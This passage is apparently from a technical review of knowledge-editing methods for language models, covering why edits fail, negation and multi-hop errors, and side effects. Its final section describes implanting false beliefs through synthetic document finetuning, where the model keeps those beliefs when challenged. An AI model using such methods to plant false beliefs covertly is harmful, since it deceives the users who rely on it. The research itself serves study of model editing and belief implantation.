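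| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7% | 49.3% | 51.3% |
| With early stopping | 65.8% | 57.6% | 50.3% |
| With the norm penalty | 85.7% | 77.1% | 58.5% |
| With both (ENCORE) | 88.8% | 78.2% | 60.1% |

An edit counted as a success if the new answer was more probable than the old one. Plain MEMIT scored near 50%, which is chance level, so the model had in effect lost the edits. With ENCORE, the edited layers' share of the residual stream stayed close to that of the original model, and the model retained far more edits. Large norms are therefore not necessary for an edit to succeed. They seem to be a harmful side effect that builds up until each new batch overwhelms the earlier edits and the rest of the model's knowledge.

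Later methods control the growth in other ways. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *More Edits, More Stable* that the editors that best withstand long sequences of edits all normalize the gradients used to find new values, using running statistics from earlier edits. Removing this step made performance collapse immediately. They prove that normalization combined with ridge regression produces updates of limited size that become nearly orthogonal to one another as editing continues. These updates still enlarge the matrix, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of updates.

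## Why the original answer can return after an edit

An edited model can answer "Antarctica" to the plain prompt about Slovenia but revert to "Europe" in another context. The old answer can return because the edit adds a vector to what the model already computes and leaves most of the weights that produced "Europe" unchanged.

### Old and new values in one output

Yan and colleagues derive this from the way an associative memory retrieves. If W is the least-squares fit to the stored pairs, its output for any key k is

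Wk = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ,  αᵢ = kᵢᵀC⁻¹k

The layer therefore returns a weighted sum of all the stored values, where each value's weight is the whitened similarity between its key and k. In this account, an edit adds the term α∗v∗ to the sum without removing the others.

This is an idealization. ROME's update adds f × (v∗ − Wk∗), where f is the retrieval fraction, so it also subtracts some of the old output. Suppose the unedited layer gives the same output, v_old, for "Slovenia" and "Republic of Slovenia". After the edit, the output for the longer name is

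(1 − f)v_old + f v∗

At f = 0.4, 60% of the old value remains. At f = 1, none of it remains in this layer's output, but attention and the unedited layers work as before and can supply "Europe" themselves.

The edited matrix also keeps the old association in usable form, since the mask that Holmov and colleagues trained could bring original answers back. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original answer was among GPT-J's ten most probable tokens in 46% of cases after ROME edits. This is weaker evidence that the old association survives, because some original answers, such as "Europe" for a question about a continent, are likely guesses anyway.

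In the invented example used earlier, "Europe" led by 5 logits and the full change shifted the balance by 10. If something else in the model adds c logits to "Europe", the old answer returns when

10f < 5 + c

If other parts of the model add nothing to the old answer (c = 0), it returns only if retrieval fails, meaning that the layer delivers less than half of the change (f < 0.5). If the layer delivers the whole change (f = 1), the old answer returns only if other parts of the model add more than 5 logits to it. A smaller shortfall in retrieval and a smaller contribution from other parts can also combine to bring the old answer back, for example when f = 0.7 and c = 3.

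### Superficial editing

*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but the old answer when a certain context comes first. In the paper's example, an edit changes the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. Llama-3-8B-Instruct then completes "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but it answers Biden if the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes before the prompt.

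The experiments used three kinds of context: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, up to three sentences long; the old answer repeated several times; and a question containing the subject, the relation and the old answer. They tested seven editing methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and all but MEND were also tested on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the old answer on prompts from CounterFact. Efficacy on the plain prompts was at least 94.9% for every method.

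| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repeated answer | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5% | 30.7% | 29.1% |
| MEND | 35.2% | 34.5% | 33.7% |
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| r-ROME | 55.0% | 64.4% | 40.5% |
| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| PMET | 70.3% | 66.7% | 39.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

The methods ranked differently in different models. With MEMIT, the old answer returned on 31% to 37% of the CounterFact prompts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the lowest range of any method. In the 14-billion-parameter model, it returned on 66% to 79%.

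Xie and colleagues built the test by editing with ROME, MEMIT and MEND and keeping only the prompts on which the old answer came back, so these rates do not estimate how often edits fail in general. PMET and AlphaEdit were not used to select prompts but still failed on about 70% of the Wikipedia prompts, so a context that undoes one method's edit often undoes another's. Some groups of prompts were also very small. Judging from the percentages, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had only 15 to 22 ZsRE prompts per context.

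All three contexts normally contain the old answer, so the model may be copying it. Repeating "Asia" before the Slovenia prompt would test this. If the model then answered "Asia", it would have taken the answer from the context, since "Asia" was never the stored answer. Xie and colleagues do not report this test. Copying cannot explain every failure, though, because in the CHED benchmark edits also succeeded less often after sentences that contained a word linked to the old answer but not the old answer itself.

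### A weaker new answer at the subject

To find the causes, Xie and colleagues ran each edited model on the plain prompt and then on the same prompt with the context before it. They then repeated the plain run with the residual stream at one token and one layer replaced by the vector from the run with context. If this changes the prediction, the context acts at least partly through that point.

Replacements in the earlier layers at the last subject token lowered the probability of the new answer, but on average did not make the old answer more probable than the new one. The old answer did become more probable, on average, after replacements in the later layers at the last token of the prompt. The researchers call this switch the "Reversal of the Residual Stream".

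When the logit lens was applied to the subject token, the new answer had a lower probability with the context than without it in the earlier layers, roughly 5 to 15 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The old answer still ranked below the new one in those layers, so the context weakens the new answer at the subject without strengthening the old one there.

A partial retrieval failure would produce this pattern, since preceding text can lower f. Xie and colleagues did not measure the keys, so the weakening could also happen after retrieval. Either way, a weaker signal at the subject did not by itself bring back the old answer on average.

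### Attention heads that supply the old answer

The rest of the effect comes from later layers. At the last token, Xie and colleagues compared the old answer's logit-lens probability before and after each MLP layer and each attention module's output matrix. MLP layers lowered this probability, but some late attention modules, such as the one in layer 27 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, raised it sharply. When they set the output of these modules to zero in the run with context and repeated the replacement experiment, the old answer no longer overtook the new one.

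An attention module has many heads, which read from earlier tokens in parallel. The researchers applied the logit lens to each head's output at the last token and selected the heads whose output gave the old answer a probability above 0.1. They then set those heads to zero while the model processed the prompt with its context. The table shows the average probability of each answer before and after this change.

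| Model | Method | Old answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | ROME | 57.2% → 35.6% | 16.5% → 20.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MEMIT | 56.9% → 37.4% | 15.7% → 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ROME | 57.8% → 36.5% | 11.8% → 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MEMIT | 57.5% → 32.4% | 12.2% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | ROME | 55.7% → 40.0% | 14.0% → 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | MEMIT | 55.0% → 37.3% | 13.8% → 22.2% |

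The heads contribute to the failure but account for only part of it. With them removed, the old answer was still more probable than the new one in all six rows. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, most of the probability it lost went to words other than the new answer. Removing heads that favor the old answer is also likely to lower its probability whatever caused the failure, and the researchers do not compare the result with removing other late heads.

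They next looked inside the heads. Singular value decomposition splits a head's output matrix into a set of directions uᵢ, so that for an input x the head adds

z = Σᵢ λᵢuᵢ,  λᵢ = σᵢvᵢᵀx

Here vᵢ is the input direction paired with uᵢ, not a stored value, and σᵢ is the strength of the pair. The researchers removed directions one at a time to find which mattered most for the old answer, then kept the top 5%, or about six of the 128 in a Llama-3-8B-Instruct head. In ROME-edited models, these directions alone placed the old answer among the top five tokens in 64% of cases for one head and 6% for another. The new answer was in the top five in at most 6% of cases for any head.

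Removing the top 5% of directions in the selected heads lowered the old answer's probability by 4.6 to 8.8 points across the three models and two methods. Removing the top 10% lowered it by 8.2 to 13.2 points and raised the new answer's probability by 5.3 to 7.5 points.

The experiment supports the claim that the heads write the old answer through these directions. Xie and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the directions encode the original knowledge. But the coefficients λᵢ depend on x, which may already contain "Europe" because the head attended to that word in the context. In that case, the directions pass on an answer that came from the prompt.

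An experiment on unlearning, which trains a model to stop revealing certain information, is relevant to this doubt. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to forget facts about chosen targets, then searched for text that made it reveal those facts again, which need not contain the answer. Late heads were again active, and removing the top 10% of directions lowered the answer's probability from 54.0% to 29.0%. This suggests that late heads can recover stored information as well as copy it, although the test covered only 50 samples.

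In most of the cases where the old answer returns in these tests, the model has therefore still retrieved the new value. The new answer leads at the subject, though more weakly than usual, and late attention then adds enough of the old answer at the end of the prompt to overtake it.

### When the question does not name the edited subject

A multi-step question can bring back the old answer without mentioning it. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The model answers "Hartford" when asked for Spain's capital, but "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship. The model has to work out "Spain" first, and by then the computation has passed the edited layers.

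They traced this in unedited GPT-J with the logit lens. At the last token of a two-step question, the unnamed subject ("Spain") was most visible in layers 15 to 17, and the final answer in layers 21 to 24. A question that names Spain shows no such earlier peak. Suppressing the unnamed subject in the residual stream at the last token in layers 17 to 19 lowered the probability of the final answer, whereas suppressing a random token had no significant effect.

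They infer that MLP layers around 17 to 21 look up the second fact, far above layers 3 to 8, which PMET edits in GPT-J. Their direct test of the MLP layers is less convincing. They remove the subject's tokens from an MLP layer's output and read the final answer's probability from that same output. A drop in probability shows that the subject and the answer overlap in one vector, but it doesn't show that the layer used the subject to find the answer.

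The position of the edited fact still makes a large difference. He et al. found the same pattern with ROME, and Shi found it with AlphaEdit (*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, 2026). The table gives the percentage of two-step questions answered correctly with the new fact.

| Source | Method and model | Edited fact comes first | Edited fact comes second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | PMET, GPT-J | 64.3% | 2.9% |
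| He and colleagues | ROME at layer 5, GPT-J | 28.3% | 3.9% |
| Shi | AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 58% | 9% |
| Shi | AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 30% | 6% |
| Shi | AlphaEdit, Qwen3-8B | 39% | 12% |

Zhang and colleagues also counted original answers on MQuAKE, a benchmark of multi-step questions about edited facts. When the edited facts came at the end of the chain of steps, editing GPT-J with PMET only slightly reduced how often the model gave the original answer, from 44.3% of the questions to 41.9%.

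The original answer can return when the model fails to retrieve the edit. *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes an edit as an extra term behind a gate that opens only for the edited subject's representation. If that subject is Spain and the question never names it, no token produces a key close to k∗ in the edited layers, and the gate stays shut. In the paper's tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for questions the model answered correctly, the unnamed subject was first detectable at the last token at layer 13 on average, which is later than the layers MEMIT usually edits in that model (4 to 8).

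### Editing the deeper layers too

Zhang and colleagues added a second edit to PMET and called the result IFMET. The second edit changes layers 16 to 20 of GPT-J and takes its keys from the last token of two-step prompts, such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". On questions whose last step uses an edited fact, the share of old answers fell from 41.9% to 24.3%, and the share of correct new answers rose from 6.5% to 33.4%.

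On a smaller set of questions, PMET answered 15.9% correctly and IFMET 28.4%. Editing the deeper layers with one-step prompts gave only 17.7%, and editing the early layers with two-step prompts gave 15.1%. An edit therefore has to both change the layers where the lookup happens and match the key that arises there. Specificity fell from 78.6% to 69.9%.

He and colleagues tried the simpler remedy of writing the same ROME edit into six layers between 5 and 20. Accuracy when the edited fact came second rose from 3.9% to 39.8%. But specificity on CounterFact fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, so the model also gave the new answer a higher probability than the correct one for most neighboring subjects. Some of the gain may come from the model giving the new answer almost everywhere.

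*ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) argues that whole layers are too coarse a target for editing. In this account, the unnamed subject activates "query neurons", which then activate "value neurons" that carry the answer. ACE edits the layers where these neurons are most important, and its multi-step accuracy exceeded PMET's by 9.44% on GPT-J and 37.46% on Qwen3-8B. Leaving out the value layers lowered accuracy by 40.45%, and leaving out the query layers lowered it by 16.51%.

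Training small additions to every layer avoids much of the problem. In Shi's tests, models given plain fine-tuning correctly answered 81% to 89% of the questions that ended with an edited fact. But the fine-tuning also changed answers about other subjects. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept only 42% of its correct answers about neighboring subjects after fine-tuning, compared with 98% after AlphaEdit.

### When the old answer returns one step later

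If the edited fact is the first step in answering a question, the question names the fact's subject and the edit can take effect, but the old fact may still influence the final answer. Shi fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the false statement that gelato comes from Portugal. When asked for the capital of the country where gelato originated, the model answered "Rome". Fine-tuned models could repeat the new facts 97% to 100% of the time, so they had learned them.

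Shi compared the residual stream at the end of a phrase like "the country where gelato originated" with the vectors that the unedited model produces for "Portugal" (the new answer) and "Italy" (the original) in a neutral sentence. At layer 24, the residual stream was closer to the new country's vector in 23% of questions before the edit and in fewer than 40% after fine-tuning. Replacing the residual stream with that vector raised accuracy from 21–28% to about 55% across the fine-tuning methods. In these cases, the model can retrieve the new fact as an answer, but its later layers still use the old one.

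Like STEAM, Shi's remedy, LEGIBLE, pulls the residual stream toward a target vector, here the unedited model's representation of "Portugal". On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, LEGIBLE raised accuracy on 213 such questions to 71%, from 30% with plain fine-tuning.

Other errors on these questions occur because the edit promotes the new answer too strongly, so the model says "Portugal" when the question asks for a capital. In GPT-J, He and colleagues found that the intermediate answer blocked the correct one in 29.8% of otherwise correct cases after a ROME edit at layer 5, compared with 3.2% before editing.

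AlphaEdit did better than fine-tuning when the edited fact came first. On the same 213 questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 53% correctly after editing with AlphaEdit, while the unedited model answered 54% of the corresponding questions about its original facts. On average, then, the model used the edited fact in a further step about as well as an original one. However, the edited model completed only 61% of the chains that it had completed before the edit. Some change is expected, because the edited chain needs a different second fact, such as the capital of Portugal instead of the capital of Italy.

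## Negated, true-or-false and implied questions about an edited fact

When the model goes back to the old answer, it has failed to apply the edit. Negated questions lead to the opposite error, in which the model gives the new answer even though the negation makes it wrong. After the Slovenia edit, a consistent model could complete "Slovenia does not belong to the continent of" with "Europe" or "Asia", but not with "Antarctica".

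A matching key contributes to this error. The words "does not" come after the token "ia", so the key at "ia" is identical to the one in the plain prompt, and the edited layer adds the same change. Let g be the gradient of the score of "Antarctica" with respect to the layer's output at "ia" on the plain prompt, and let g_neg be the same gradient on the negated prompt. Adding a small residual embedding r changes the two scores by about gᵀr and g_negᵀr. The search for v∗ makes gᵀr large without using g_neg. If the two gradients are similar, the edit makes "Antarctica" more likely on both prompts.

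### Negating the prompt or the edit

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine methods, including MEMIT, PMET, EMMET and AlphaEdit, on four datasets. They made 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. One edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The researchers inserted the statement that it is English or that it is not English, then gave the model a prompt ending in "is" or "is not" and counted how often the output matched "English" exactly. The table gives the range across the nine methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

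| Dataset | Positive edit, positive prompt | Positive edit, negated prompt | Negated edit, positive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6–98.4% | 66.9–76.7% | 75.6–86.4% |
| ZsRE | 93.6–96.4% | 83.0–88.6% | 81.9–91.9% |
| MQuAKE | 77.9–96.7% | 52.4–64.9% | 67.3–81.8% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.1–78.3% | 4.2–8.2% | 34.2–55.8% |

In the last two columns, a consistent model would score close to zero. The paper states that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets, but its figures support this for only three. On Wiki-Counterfact, the edited models rarely gave the new answer to a negated prompt, and the rate was also low on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (2% to 15%). The dataset's long answers, such as "British Broadcasting Corporation", are harder to match exactly, but length cannot fully explain the low rates, because answers from the same dataset matched far more often when the edit was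 negated and the prompt was positive. The edit still had an effect on this dataset's negated prompts in Llama, where the new answer was more probable than the old one on 76% to 81% of them.

The results for negated edits follow from the editing procedure, no part of which represents a denial. To insert "is not English", the methods search for a vector that makes "English" likely after "is not", and store it at the same key they would use for a positive edit.

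Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to shortcuts and compare editing to an adversarial attack, in which a little noise added to a picture of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon. Both procedures search for a small change that produces a chosen output. An edit may therefore link "Darrieux" directly to "English", with the words in between contributing little. They infer this from the outputs and do not trace it inside the model. Negating the prompt lowered the rate by 20 to 31 points on CounterFact and by 57 to 73 points on Wiki-Counterfact, so the words in between contribute more than this account suggests.

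The experiment also lacks a baseline from unedited models. A model that stores Darrieux's language as French could correctly complete "is not" with "English", so the edit may not have caused some of these outputs.

### How unedited models handle negation

Unedited models often fail similar tests on facts they know. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) negated questions that a model had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. The rate was 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 71% for Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. On the two factual datasets, the Llama model's rates were 57% and 87%. The 67% to 77% for CounterFact edits in the closely related Llama-3-8B-Instruct falls between these two rates. The prompts and scoring differ, but much of the edited model's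 failure on negated prompts probably comes from its general difficulty with negation.

An edit may still make the problem worse. Yoon and colleagues found that models repeat an answer more often when they are more confident in it, and Gupta and colleagues found that edited answers tend to have unnaturally high probabilities. A fair test would compare edited and genuine facts in which the same model is equally confident.

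The mechanism that Yoon and colleagues describe gives another reason to expect trouble with negated questions. In Gemma 3-12B, negation shifts the residual stream at the end of the prompt in nearly the same direction for every question, with an average cosine of 0.85 to the mean shift. Subtracting this direction restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases. After the shift, some attention heads attend less to "Spain" and so retrieve less of "Madrid". Other heads attend more to the words that specify the type of answer, and certain MLP neurons promote an alternative such as "Paris". Negation therefore weakens the original answer without explicitly ruling it out, and the model still gives that answer if its support is strong enough.

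ROME writes its vector at the subject, the position these heads attend to less. Holmov and colleagues found that this vector is unusually strong in GPT-2 XL, so the heads could still move enough of "Antarctica" to the end of the prompt even with less attention on "Slovenia".

Inserting negated statements as edits does not solve the problem either. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) used AlphaEdit to insert such statements, aiming to help models judge whether negated text contains false claims. Performance on negated text improved slightly, but performance on the original, unnegated text fell on one benchmark.

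### True-or-false statements

In a second test, Liu and colleagues checked whether edited models accept the new fact when the correct output is "True" rather than the new answer itself. They turned each edit into a statement, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and told the model to act as a strict fact-checker and reply "True" or "False". The table shows how often the edited models replied "True", again as a range across methods.

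| Dataset | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 46.1–76.5% | 27.0–37.3% |
| ZsRE | 60.0–70.9% | 45.6–55.4% |
| MQuAKE | 16.3–34.2% | 11.9–16.8% (EMMET: 74.1%) |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 45.8–65.8% | 12.9–18.8% |

These rates are mostly far below efficacy. On Qwen, for example, MEMIT inserted 93.4% of the CounterFact edits, but the edited model labeled only 37.3% of the statements true. EMMET on MQuAKE is the exception, which is strange because EMMET inserted only 38.2% of the facts.

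The scoring lowers the rates. Liu and colleagues left out statements the model labelled true both before and after the edit, but kept those it labelled true before and false after. A statement the model already labelled true could therefore count as a failure but never as a success. The instruction also puts text before the subject, which changes the key, so some edits may have failed at retrieval.

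The remaining gap is consistent with how the search works. The search finds a vector that makes the model output "English". In this test, the statement already contains "English", and the later layers have to compare it with what they retrieve about Darrieux and output "True". The search does not select for vectors that support this comparison.

### What an edit would need in order to carry over

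Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026), in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, ask when an edit would update its logical consequences automatically. They call the belief that small weight changes do this the linear propagation assumption. If s(q) is the model's score for a fact q, such as the log-probability of its answer, a small weight change Δθ alters it by

Δs(q) ≈ φ_qᵀΔθ

where φ_q is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights. Raising the score of a fact should lower the score of its negation by the same amount. Raising "Slovenia lies in Antarctica" should equally raise the inverse, "Antarctica contains Slovenia". For this to hold whatever the weight change, the gradients must satisfy

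φ_not-q = −φ_q,  φ_inverse-q = φ_q

and the gradients of unrelated facts must be linearly independent, so that an edit can change one fact without the others.

The first condition does not hold in real models. It requires a cosine of −1 between the gradients for a fact and its negation, but across 410 such pairs the average was 0.85 in Qwen3-4B, 0.86 in Qwen3-30B and 0.62 in OLMo-3-7B. Chang and colleagues computed these gradients only for the last layer and the output matrix. Both prompts have the same target word, so if they also produce similar final states, their gradients for the output matrix will almost necessarily be similar. The middle layers that ROME edits could give different values.

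A high cosine also does not rule out a consistent edit. Suppose the gradients φ_q and φ_not-q both have length 1 and their cosine is 0.85. A step along φ_q raises the negation's score by 85% as much as the fact's. A step along φ_q − φ_not-q raises the fact's score and lowers the negation's by the same amount, but it has to be about 3.7 times as long to raise the fact's score as much as the first step does. An editing method could search for such a step if its loss included negated prompts.

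Locate-then-edit methods harm answers to negated questions but barely affect answers to inverse questions, which should change. This is because a question about what Antarctica contains has "Antarctica" as its subject, and its key usually has little whitened similarity to the key for Slovenia.

The paper's first two theorems describe models that would meet both conditions. Their gradients would combine a factor for the pair of entities with a factor for the relation, and negation would flip the sign of the relation factor. Some of the entity-pair factors would also change sign if the two entities were swapped. Inverting the relation as well would flip the relation factor, and the two sign changes would cancel.

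The third theorem concerns facts joined by "and", which Chang and colleagues treat as the simplest case of multi-step reasoning. They assume that the gradient for "p and q" depends on the gradients of p and q through a function F that is linear in each argument. Let u be the gradient of p. Since "p and p" means the same as p, F(u, u) = u. The gradient of "not p" is −u, so the same rule gives F(−u, −u) = −u. But F is linear in each argument, so the two minus signs cancel and F(−u, −u) = F(u, u) = u. Therefore u = −u, so u must be zero, and no small update could change the fact.

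This rules out a guarantee that every possible weight change will be logically consistent. But an editor needs only one suitable change, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that an edit could still succeed through a chosen direction or through effects beyond the linear approximation. They tested the approximation by changing one MLP layer of Qwen3-4B. It predicted the change in score well up to a step size of 0.01, but at 0.1 the actual changes grew only about a fifth as fast as predicted. An edit that takes "Antarctica" from almost no probability to near certainty may well be too large for the theory to apply.

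### Damage from a single edit

One edit can also disturb knowledge about another subject without lowering the usual scores. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, give an example about the basketball players Klay Thompson and Stephen Curry. In a Llama model's output before the edit, each had played only for the Golden State Warriors. After the edit, the output included Thompson's change of teams, as intended, but also credited Curry with a championship won with the Toronto Raptors. Efficacy and specificity were both 100% despite this error.

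Their analysis bounds the unwanted change an edit causes for an unrelated key. For ROME, the bound depends on the whitened similarity between the edited key and the unrelated one, so it describes the same interference as the retrieval fraction.

Gu and colleagues also argue that editing conflicts with preservation. They added a term to ROME's search that penalizes overlap between the edit and the keys of five protected entities. When the penalty weight was above 0.05, the search did not finish within 1,000 steps. They claim that the gradients of the two goals can cancel only if the protected keys are parallel to k∗. This is incorrect, because a sum of squared errors has a minimum for any set of keys, and MEMIT's formula gives one. With only five protected keys, a matrix can even meet every condition exactly, provided that k∗ is not a linear combination of them. The slow search therefore does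 not establish a general limit on least-squares editing.

A measurement in the paper's appendix raises a more practical doubt about AlphaEdit. The matrices related to its projection had ranks of 14,293 to 14,326 out of a possible 14,336. If these are the ranks of the projection itself, it blocks only 10 to 43 directions and protects very little. The appendix also suggests the opposite, that edits can use only 10 to 43 directions, but this is hard to reconcile with the 96.6% success rate the paper reports for AlphaEdit.

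To detect hidden damage, Gu and colleagues sample five answers to each of six paraphrases of a question and convert the answers to vectors. Their uncertainty measure averages the spread of the vectors within each paraphrase and the distance between the mean vectors of different paraphrases. It rose by between 12% and 86% after edits with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

But it also rose by 16% to 79% with IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt and changes no weights. Some of the increase may therefore come from conflict between the new fact and the model's other knowledge, however the fact is inserted. In a check with 20 main questions, human ratings fell by 0.2 to 0.95 points on a five-point scale after editing. Before any edit, ratings in ROME's group were already about one point below the others, so differences this small are hard to interpret. The paper offers a way to diagnose damage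 but not to prevent it.

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) also finds standard specificity scores too insensitive. It proposes measuring on a continuous scale how far a model's behavior shifts after an edit.

### Predicting which facts will change

An edit should change some related facts and leave others alone. If it makes Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the model should also infer that he speaks Arabic. On the logical implications category of RippleEdits, a benchmark for such effects, Park and colleagues measured accuracy of 19% for MEMIT, 21% for AlphaEdit and 26% for SUIT after 100 single edits. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* used a broader set of related facts and averaged results from five methods on GPT-J. About 63% of the facts that should have changed did, but 65%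 of those that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to predict these effects in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine between the gradients of two facts' answer probabilities. In tests of ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B, its correlation with how well related facts updated reached 0.85. GradSim also helps explain two errors that models made after an edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syria. They completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and facts and their negations had very similar gradients. They also tended to answer "Syria" when asked about his language, and the gradient for "Syria" was closer to the edit's than the gradient for "Arabic" was. GradSim can therefore predict where a change will spread, even when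 it shouldn't, but Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation for facts that should stay the same.

A simpler measure than GradSim predicts side effects better. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, measure how similar the residual streams of two facts are at the last subject token, in the last layer that editing methods usually change. They tested 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and another fact, using five editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. The rank correlation between this similarity and the size of the side effect was 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim. We would expect this from the retrieval formula, because the edited layer computes its key from the residual stream at the same token. They chose pairs that covered a wide range of effects, so the correlations may be lower for randomly chosen facts.

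An edit can also reduce accuracy more when the model knows many facts about the subject. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, trained small GPT-2-style models on invented facts about 200 entities and edited them with ROME. When a few entities had many connections and most had few, as in real data, the number of connections had a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the loss of accuracy after an edit. When connections were spread more evenly, the correlation was 0.26 to 0.33.

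This pattern arises partly because a subject with more facts has more that an edit can change. The edited models still answered over 99% of questions that applied the same relation to other subjects, but only 17% to 57% of questions about the edited subject. Among facts about the same subject, those whose relation resembled the edited one were more likely to change.

In the GPT-J study, moderate key similarity was associated with more of the wanted changes, but very high similarity could reduce them when the new answers differed. Unwanted changes became more common as similarity rose, and this association was clearest for facts whose keys lie close together.

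The same paper derives a limit on the residual embedding r. Suppose an edit must leave the output for another key unchanged, and let d be the cosine between that key and the edited key k. Only the part of k that is orthogonal to the other key can then carry the edit. If the update can stretch a vector by at most a factor of B,

‖r‖ ≤ B‖k‖√(1 − d²)

At d = 0.9, the longest possible residual embedding is 44% as long as at d = 0. The paper's method, JNO, therefore penalizes long residual embeddings more heavily when their keys are close to those of facts it should preserve. It also searches for the new values of related facts together and cancels the edit if too many of those values fail to produce their intended answers. On RippleEdits, JNO improved the spread of wanted changes and the preservation of other facts by at least 7% each.

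## Whether probes can tell edited facts from genuine knowledge

The true-or-false test depends on the word an edited model outputs. Researchers can also examine the model's activations to see whether it represents a statement as true or false. If a model answers "Antarctica" but its activations for "Slovenia is in Antarctica" still resemble those for false statements, the edit has changed the answer without changing how the model represents the fact.

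### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a linear probe that separates true statements from false ones. Researchers run a model on statements whose truth they know and record the residual stream h at one layer, usually at the last token. They then fit a vector w and a number b so that

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(wᵀh + b))

is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The model's own weights stay fixed.

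To test the edit that moves Slovenia to Antarctica, researchers would apply the trained probe to two statements, one placing the country in Antarctica and the other in Europe. If the probe's labels for them swap after the edit, the model now represents the Antarctica statement more like the true statements used to train the probe.

A swap doesn't prove that later layers use the direction w, or that w represents truth. True statements tend to be more familiar to a model than false ones, so a probe can distinguish them by familiarity. Training a model on thousands of texts that repeat a false fact makes that fact familiar too.

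A probe's performance also depends on its training statements and layer. In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts*, a LessWrong post, probes for Llama-3 8B generalized best to other datasets when trained on statements about translations between Spanish and English, with a mean accuracy of 93.5%. The best layer varied, but the middle layer was generally competitive.

### Implanting a story instead of a triple

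The most detailed probing study of implanted facts is by Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*. They wrote a description of several paragraphs for each of 24 facts, with background and consequences, and implanted one story at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They compared three methods:

- **Prompting.** Claude wrote 20 system prompts for each fact, and the researchers kept the most convincing one.
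- **AlphaEdit.** The researchers split each story into single-sentence claims and inserted these as edits.
- **Synthetic document finetuning (SDF).** A language model wrote 40,000 documents that treat the fact as true, such as news articles and textbook passages, averaging about 500 tokens each. The researchers then trained the model on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

The model behaved very differently depending on the method. After SDF implanted the false claim that bakers use a 450°F oven for cakes, the model used that temperature in related tasks. It usually held to SDF facts when given arguments against them, except for some of the least plausible. Prompted facts also influenced related tasks, but the model often abandoned them when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly on both kinds of test. One edit was meant to make the model believe that Kansas voters had passed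 an abortion amendment in 2022, but when told to answer according to what it actually believed, the model correctly said they had rejected it.

The rank of the weight change does not explain SDF's advantage. SDF normally adds matrices of rank 64 to the weights, but rank-one matrices also worked well when training lasted ten passes instead of one. ROME's update also has rank one, but it changes only one matrix, and SDF probably changes many.

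Variety in the documents mattered more. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of prompts used to generate them. Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much worse on questions that required reasoning from the fact. Varied documents present a fact in many contexts, and so with many keys, whereas a locate-then-edit method writes the fact at a single key.

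### The standard probe

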